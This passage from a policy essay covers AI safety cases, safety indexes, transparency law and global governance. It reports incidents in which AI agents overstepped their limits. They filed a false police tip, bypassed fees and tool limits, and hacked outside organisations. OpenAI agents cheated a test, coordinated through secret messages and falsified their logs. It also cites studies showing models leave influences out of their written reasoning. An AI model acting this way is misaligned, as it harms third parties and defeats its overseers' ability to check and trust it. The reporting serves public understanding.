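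For the most serious hazards, several companies also set capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company therefore decides how to respond before it has a product waiting to launch. This works less well when nobody can tell whether a model has reached the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

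A safety case brings this material together in a written argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is tolerable for a stated use. In an early example for frontier models, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument's narrow scope excludes catastrophes caused mainly by people's harmful intentions, and lesser faults such as flattering the user.

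A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it would not try. Inability is the simplest to test, but it becomes harder to claim as models improve. The other two need evidence about unusual situations, including attacks on the safeguards and cases where the model might behave differently because it has recognised a test.

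A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe, so outsiders can find the weak steps in it, which they can't do from a table of test scores. But it covers only hazards that somebody thought of, and the company that writes it usually also decides whether it is good enough.

### Two outside assessments

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It summarises existing research and does not recommend policies. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, the International AI Safety Report 2026. It covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects such as those on jobs, so it treats safety more broadly than the Bletchley agenda did. One of its main findings is that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that several companies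 added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

While that review assesses the science, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. For the summer edition, staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey. Seven experts then graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall result and the two areas most relevant to the dispute over what safety means.

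| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Six of the nine companies failed on "existential safety", which covers preparation for risks to humanity as a whole. The ranking also depends on the kind of safety. Meta came fourth overall but did worse on current harms than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

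Reviewers found that some of the companies' safety frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. They also found that the leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. They were unimpressed by research into reading a model's internal workings or written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

The grades measure what companies do about safety and how much they disclose, not how often their products hurt people, so a secretive company with a harmless model could fail. The panel was small, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, so it may also have chosen reviewers who take those risks seriously. Still, only a very large bias could have produced a column of Ds and Fs if the companies were doing well.

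### When a model acts on real websites

Hazard lists and content tests suit a system that produces answers. An AI agent carries out tasks, often by using a browser or running code, which creates problems that the usual meanings of "safe" do not cover well.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police found out only when Anthropic told them in October.

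Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases Claude could not complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

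Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

None of the three meanings of "safe AI" fits the false tip. It injured nobody, and the same sentence would have been harmless content in a chat window. It was also nowhere near a catastrophe, and a small model was enough to produce it. The engineering definition comes closest, because ISO/IEC use the term "hazardous event" for something that can cause harm, whether or not it does. A false lead can waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family, though a spam filter prevented that here. But probably nobody had put "invents evidence in a murder case" on a hazard list, and nobody can list every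 form on the internet.

The server case is a problem for the definition of security. To the server's owner, it looks like an ordinary break-in, but no person intended an attack. For Anthropic, it was a safety failure, because its own model did something it should not have. Perhaps the simplest solution is for the owner to treat the model as an adversary, since the owner needs the same defences whatever the intent behind the intrusion.

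Earlier, in July, Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in which its models hacked three outside organisations during tests (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). One expert in that article blamed the set-up, arguing that a model given a goal and left to choose its methods will sometimes do things its operators never intended.

In August the British institute reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

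The set-up of these tests clearly contributed to the problem, but does not fully explain it. In a September assessment of the earlier hacking incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The cases it published in October were much milder, but some came from its own internal use of Claude rather than from tests.

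For agents, then, "safe" has to include staying within the limits people set, even when crossing them would finish the job and do no visible damage. Testers can check this fairly directly by giving a model a task it cannot complete within the rules and seeing whether it stops. The people at risk also include the owners of websites the agent visits. These owners have not agreed to terms of service or received any benefit, so they have a good claim to the stricter standard that the British scale sets for protecting the public.

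### Present harms or catastrophe

People disagree about whether AI safety should mainly address the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and fraud, or catastrophes that have not happened.

The best argument for focusing on present harms is that their victims exist and can often prove what happened to them. Regulators can measure these harms, try a remedy and see whether it works. The victims also tend to have little influence, so governments can easily postpone dealing with their problems when they turn to something more dramatic. The Bletchley organisers answered that other bodies were already dealing with bias, but such arrangements can disappear. In the United States, the federal government has stopped enforcing much of the law against unequal outcomes. Kyle could at least point to a programme on fairness in the same department.

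The best argument for focusing on catastrophic risk is that society cannot learn from a disaster it does not recover from. People who lose a job because of a biased algorithm can sue, and the developer can fix the model. Nobody can correct an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control in this way, so precautions have to be in place beforehand. Kyle wrote in his letter that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over 18 months. David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

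Multiplying probability by severity seems to favour this side, but the result depends mostly on the probability assumed. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills ten million people means an expected 10,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected number is one. No test can currently tell these probabilities apart, which is a reason to distrust precise estimates of catastrophe but hardly a reason to assume that the risk is tiny.

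The two sides compete for testers and money, since an expert who spends a month testing models for biological weapons risks cannot spend it testing hiring tools. They disagree less about agents. A model that gets around a fee to reach some data is a minor nuisance today, but people who worry about catastrophe fear the same behavior in a more capable model with access to a laboratory or a power grid.

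## Transparent

Under the Rome Call, AI must be understandable to everyone, whereas the OECD and UNESCO texts let disclosure vary with the audience. The second approach is more workable, because transparency depends on what information someone discloses, who receives it and how they can use it. If a transparency requirement leaves out any of the three, it is hard to tell whether anyone has met it.

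If a hospital published every parameter of a model that sorts emergency patients, a researcher could run the model and look for errors, but a patient who wanted to know why it sent her home would learn nothing from the parameters. The questionnaire in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026) allows for such differences by giving people roles, such as choosing a model for a chatbot or briefing a government on new rules. People in the chatbot role rank options that include the model's confidence in each answer, its sources and its training data. Confidence and sources can help someone decide whether to believe an answer, but training data would help little.

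### Six kinds of transparency

| Kind | Who mainly uses it | What they can do with it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is AI | People who talk to it or see its output | Decide how far to trust it | Whether it works well |
| Documentation of data and tests | Buyers, researchers, regulators | Compare models and find gaps in testing | Why it made a particular decision |
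| Explanation of one decision | The person affected | Correct a mistake or appeal | How it treats everyone else |
| Logs | Auditors and investigators | Reconstruct what happened | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Incident reports | Regulators and other developers | Prevent a repeat | How it behaves the rest of the time |
| Published weights | People with the skills and hardware | Run, test and change the model | What it learned from and who uses it |

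A company can provide any of these without the others. A bank can tell customers that its chatbot is a machine but keep no logs. A developer can document its tests thoroughly, as US agencies now expect of language-model vendors, without being able to explain any of its model's answers.

Published weights usually come without the training data, so they provide only partial transparency. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Developers can publish both weights and data, as those of the Swiss model Apertus did, along with the training code. Apertus scored 38 out of 42, compared with an average of 26.9, in *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark that checked the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act.

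### What the Hiroshima code asks companies to publish

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under its main reporting duty, a company should publish a transparency report with every significant new release. The report should cover what the system can do, where it falls short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. It should be clear enough that users, and organisations that build the system into their own products, can interpret the system's output.

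Companies should also disclose their policies for managing risk, including privacy policies where appropriate. They should share information about incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia, though they need not publish it. Where technically feasible, they should mark AI-generated content, for example with a watermark that identifies the model or service, though the mark need not identify the user.

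The code specifies audiences quite well, but it leaves the amount of detail to the company. A report must contain "meaningful information", and the company decides what is meaningful. The code is vaguest on training data, where it calls only for "appropriate transparency".

### What EU law requires

The European Union has made some of these duties binding. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains four separate obligations, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. Under the Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops a system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

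- Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that others can detect where it came from.
- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric traits such as facial features.
- Deployers must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text.

Generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, gave them the extra time. It also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, but the law firm Cobalt stresses that it did not postpone Article 50 as a whole. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

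The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026). The code of practice on marking and labelling is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it "may expect closer scrutiny", according to Stephenson Harwood.

Article 50 mostly requires the first kind of transparency in the table. A viewer learns that a machine produced a picture, but not whether the picture is accurate or what data the model was trained on. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to provide more documentation and publish a summary of the training content.

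### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, concerns catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) sets out most of the duties below. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million.

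| What | Who must disclose it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, intended uses, types of output and a way to contact the developer | Every frontier developer, by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| A framework for assessing catastrophic risk, using outside evaluators and securing unreleased weights | Large developers, with a review every year | The public |
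| Critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | Large developers | The same office, in confidence |

Each violation can cost up to $1 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that because companies hold much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. The report adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

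The public sees only part of this. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly move disclosure "behind closed doors". Confidentiality is sensible for a report that describes an unfixed weakness, but anonymised summaries will not help customers decide which companies to avoid.

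The first big test of the incident rule showed how little it covers. During an internal test in June and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers a short list of incidents that happen outside testing, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

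The agents had also falsified parts of their own activity logs. An organisation that relies on logs to investigate an agent therefore has to keep them where the agent cannot alter them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. Neither the request nor the order amends SB 53.

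### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release.

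Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed 89.4% of the time, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Companies could contest their scores and disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. Companies disclosed least about these topics:

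| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subject matter of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and energy used in development | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
| How the company obtained its training data | 31% |

Companies were more willing to publish test results, but outsiders could rarely check them. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their models' capabilities, yet only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because its training data included the answers.

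The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency appears to have risen and then fallen sharply. Both changes are partly due to changes in the researchers' method. In 2024 they began asking companies for reports, which included information the companies had never disclosed before. In 2025 the researchers made many indicators stricter and replaced others, leaving only nine of the 100 unchanged. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

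DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights but scored only 32 and 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing training data, and that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. IBM met all 34 indicators about resources, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. IBM may also have risked less by doing so, since it put the cost of its model at about $10 million, far less than that of a frontier model.

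### Explanations that only sound right

An explanation of an AI system's output is plausible if it sounds right to the reader, and faithful if it reflects how the system produced that output. If a manager rejects a candidate out of dislike but writes "not enough experience" in the file, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This text is not always a complete record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options to push models towards a particular choice. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that choice, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the reordering.

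*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 open-weight models trained to reason at length. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. For example, one kind of hint invited the model to agree with somebody's suggested answer, and another put the answer in metadata. Young then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in the 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the model's answer.

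The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size. By a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it when they answer. Answers are also usually much shorter than the reasoning, so some of the gap may come from brevity. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

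The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases by three methods.

A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026), looked at a more realistic kind of influence. It gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and then asked for an opinion. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned. In both cases, it was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails, notes and browsing history. The study used 5,000 such samples and 100 controls without a preference.

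Gema and colleagues set a stricter test than whether the reasoning mentioned the preference. It had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording that decision:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the user's views, and this is stated in the reasoning for 40% of those answers, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the user's views with no record of why.

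All 15 models recorded the decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. This is a problem for anyone supervising AI agents, because agents get much of their information from tools. The measurements depend on another model's judgement of each text, but a second judge from a different company reproduced the main pattern.

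*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues that such tests can be too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair, since no explanation includes every influence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for catching problems than for ruling them out. If a model writes "the user is conservative, so I'll argue against the plan", a monitor can act on it, but if no such sentence appears, that is only weak evidence that the user's politics made no difference.

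### Does seeing a system give anyone control over it?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people who demand transparency often expect too much from it. Looking inside a system does not mean understanding it, especially when its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, changing data and how people use it. A company can also hide something important in a mass of documents. Someone who does understand the problem may have no power to fix it, in which case disclosure mainly shifts the burden onto the public. For example, if a chatbot's maker publishes a 200-page report and a user is later harmed, the maker can reply that the report disclosed the risk.

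This argument is convincing about disclosure to ordinary users, but few of them need to read the 200 pages if experts, courts and journalists do. A researcher can spot a missing test, a lawyer can cite a published promise in a case against a company that broke it, and a reporter can explain both to the public.

The Hugging Face hack supports both sides. After OpenAI's disclosure, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier incident that the company had not disclosed. Mission Local also reports that OpenAI limited the researchers to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. They had to agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Members of Congress demanded key records, with little success.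 Disclosure allowed outsiders to start investigating, but they could not get much further without a legal right to the remaining information. The attorney general is better placed to obtain that information than a research group.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because its model gives her a score of 540 and the cut-off is 600. The applicant, a financial regulator and a rival bank all ask the bank to be transparent about the model.

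The applicant needs the main reasons for her refusal, in plain language, and a way to challenge them. The model's weights would not help her, nor would a notice that the bank uses AI. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to specific reasons. Those reasons also have to match what actually led to the refusal. The bank's letter cites her income, but her file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name. The bank can test the letter's explanation by changing one input at a time. If raising her income by a fifth brings the score only to 552, while deleting the missed payment brings it to 615, the explanation is plausible but wrong. Relying on it, she would spend a year trying to earn more when she could have corrected the record in a week.

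To know how the model treats everyone, the regulator needs approval and error rates for different groups, the source of the training data, and logs of which model version made each decision. It should also be able to test the model with invented applications, because a bank can choose to share only favourable test results. Some of this information is personal or commercially sensitive, so the regulator should get it in confidence. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so the Act's fuller duties for such models are among those that the Omnibus postponed.

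The rival may want the weights, the list of inputs and the exact cut-off, which would save it the cost of building its own model, but it has no good claim to them. If the bank advertises its model as fairer than its competitors', though, the rival can reasonably ask how the bank measured this, and the bank should publish the method and the results. Customers could use them too.

The bank can answer both the applicant and the regulator without giving its rival anything of value. The reasons it gives the applicant reveal little about the model as a whole, and the regulator can keep what it learns confidential. The bank therefore could not justify disclosing nothing to anyone by citing the rival's interest.

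## How governments, companies, academics and civil society reach agreement

Governments and companies keep agreeing to texts that use the five words, although each word has several meanings. The value of such an agreement depends partly on who wrote the draft, who could comment on it, and who could have blocked it.

### What counts as consensus

The standards bodies ISO and IEC define consensus in their guide to standards vocabulary as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. They add in a note that consensus need not be unanimous.

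Suppose 20 organisations are negotiating a text on face recognition. Nineteen accept it, and a charity objects. A unanimity rule would block the text, and a majority vote would pass it by 19 to 1. Under the ISO/IEC definition of consensus, the chair has to decide whether the objection is sustained, whether it is substantial, and whether the charity represents an important part of the interests concerned. If no other organisation there represents the people whose faces would be scanned, the charity surely does. But a chair who treats it as just one of 20 organisations will go ahead, and can still call the result a consensus.

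ISO backs up this judgement with a vote. A draft international standard passes only if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 29 members voted for a draft and 11 voted against, it would fail despite 72.5% support, because 27.5% opposed it.

The weakest form of agreement is a sponsor's summary, in which the organiser of a meeting writes down what it thinks the participants agreed. Nobody votes on it, and a participant who disagrees with it may not see it until it is published.

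AI principles have come out of four main procedures:

| Procedure | Example | Who drafts | Who comments | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | 52 appointed experts | The public | Members, if enough of them object |
| Open drafting | EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent chairs | About 1,000 participants | The Commission and member states |
| Negotiation between states | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Experts, then governments | Governments and observers | In practice, a determined group of states |
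| Private talks | Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | The convenor | Invited participants | Not public |

### The EU expert group and its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. About half came from companies or business associations, and the rest mostly from universities and civil society. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments from the public, and issued the final version in April 2019. People outside the group had no vote, and the Commission was free to ignore the guidelines.

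Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel on the day they came out. He and a machine-learning expert from the online retailer Zalando had been assigned to draft "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. By Metzinger's account, the chair, a former president of Nokia, first asked them to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and then many industry members, and others who wanted a positive vision, insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The published guidelines discuss both practices under the milder heading of "critical concerns".

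Metzinger called this ethics washing, in which companies promote debate about ethics to delay regulation. This is one participant's account, and one of the two people drafting the red lines worked for a company, so the split was not simply between industry and everyone else. Metzinger also thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world at the time.

Two months later, the same group revived one of the red lines by recommending a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale, and the EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring since February 2025. The red line on weapons never became law because the Act does not cover military systems. Procedure may partly explain why the group dropped a red line that the EU later enacted. In a group that works by consensus, a few determined members can get a sentence deleted, while the European Parliament and the member states could pass the AI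 Act over the objections of a minority.

### The EU code of practice

The EU used a much more open procedure for its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office invited anyone with a relevant interest to take part, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, ran four working groups and wrote the code. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, and the Commission and the member states approved it three weeks later.

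No participant had a veto, but companies' ability to refuse to sign was nearly as useful. The code would have gone ahead if a charity had walked out, but it would have applied to hardly anyone if every large developer had refused to sign. The chairs therefore had good reason to listen to developers most closely. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, complained that developers got their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had far less access.

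Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer, but none of the big Chinese developers did.

These refusals are some evidence that the companies did not simply write the code themselves. Meta's refusal also did less damage than refusing to sign a pledge would have, because Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

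### Negotiation between states

Twenty-four experts drafted UNESCO's Recommendation in 2020, and UNESCO consulted the public. Governments negotiated the text in 2021. In this kind of negotiation, delegates usually put disputed words in square brackets and bargain until they can remove the brackets. Companies and charities may attend as observers, but only states decide. Because the aim is to adopt the text without a vote, a group of states that keeps objecting to a phrase can often get it weakened or removed.

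Summit declarations are faster to agree. The host government circulates a draft, officials from other countries propose changes, and each government decides whether to endorse the result. A government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it without blocking it. Since the endorsers all support the declaration by definition, it is more informative to look at which governments did not endorse it.

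### From Paris to New Delhi

The AI Action Summit in Paris ended on 11 February 2025 with a statement that about 60 countries endorsed, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse it. A year later, both endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India's government announced on 21 February 2026 that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Published totals vary, partly because some include the organisations as countries and partly because more governments joined later.

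| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main theme | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet | Sharing the benefits of AI, under a Sanskrit motto about the welfare of all |
| Qualities AI should have | "Open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | Secure, trustworthy and robust |
| Inclusion | Narrower digital divides and less market concentration | Wider access to AI resources, skills and social services |
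| Environment | A priority in its own right | Mostly a matter of efficient systems |
| Governance | More international coordination | Voluntary frameworks and industry-led measures |
| United States and United Kingdom | Declined | Endorsed |

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Neither complaint explains why Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no clearer on governance and says little about national security. Britain denied that it had been following the United States, but the two countries took the same position on both texts.

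The American position was more consistent. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and the United States endorsed the declaration that same week. It could do both because the declaration's initiatives are voluntary.

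The wording had moved towards what the United States could accept, and the meaning of "inclusive" had narrowed further towards access, which every government wants more of. The larger number of endorsements therefore does not show that governments had moved closer together. In return, India, as host, had the world's most important AI power taking part in the process, and a government that endorses one declaration may find it harder to reject the next.

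### The first UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations tried to include everyone in its first annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended, alongside companies, academics and civil society. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns describe it as the first universal forum with a mandate from the UN General Assembly in which governments and others can deliberate together on governing AI. It gives governments a place to compare their approaches but does not replace smaller forums such as the G7 and the OECD. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

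The General Assembly set up the Dialogue by consensus, along with a scientific panel of 40 researchers. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026), who runs the Partnership on AI and co-led a session in Geneva, stresses that all 193 member states established the panel. She contrasts it with the G7 summit, held the month before the Geneva session, where heads of state sat at a table with technology executives. But when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, it had to vote, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

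Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns searched governments' statements in Geneva for a shared understanding to build on, but found none on human rights or basic principles of governance. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. But the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye in theirs. Many participants wanted some coordination but said little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

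The scholars' conclusion that a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions" goes a little further than their evidence. Japan and Türkiye belong to the OECD and adopted its AI principles, which include human rights. UNESCO's members, including most of the Group of 77, adopted a text that refers to human rights throughout. A government that leaves rights out of a short speech may just have other priorities. The difference in priorities still matters, because the Dialogue has limited time and cannot compel anyone.

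The scholars thought the Dialogue could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, universal access to AI together with the ability to set conditions on that access. The hosts found much the same common ground in New Delhi.

### Nine governments and nine companies

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, SpaceX or any Chinese developer. Five of the nine countries are European, and the nine have about 340 million people in total, or 4% of the world's population.

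No university or civil society group is on the list either. Yet in the declaration's first and third commitments, "policy makers, researchers and developers" promise, for example, to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about incidents. The researchers could be those who work for the signatories. If the phrase means researchers in general, the governments and companies promised on behalf of people who had not signed.

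The new declaration calls for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Compared with the February 2025 statement from the same city, it replaces "inclusive" with availability and drops fairness between groups. But it is much more specific about safety than either summit text. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

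The verbs show where negotiators got firm promises and where they did not:

| Topic | What developers of frontier models do |
|---|---|
| Disclosing capabilities, limits and known risks | "Commit" |
| Being able to shut down models within their control, even during training | "Commit" |
| Testing by independent evaluators | "Commit", but only "where appropriate" and consistent with existing practice |
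| People stripping the safeguards out of open-weight models | "Acknowledge" the risk |
| Continuous risk management and internal testing | "Recognize the importance" |

Several signatories publish or host open-weight models, among them Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face. This may be why the text they signed only acknowledges the risk of such models and also mentions their benefits. It could also be because nobody knows how to stop people from removing safeguards once they have the weights. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the earlier drafts.

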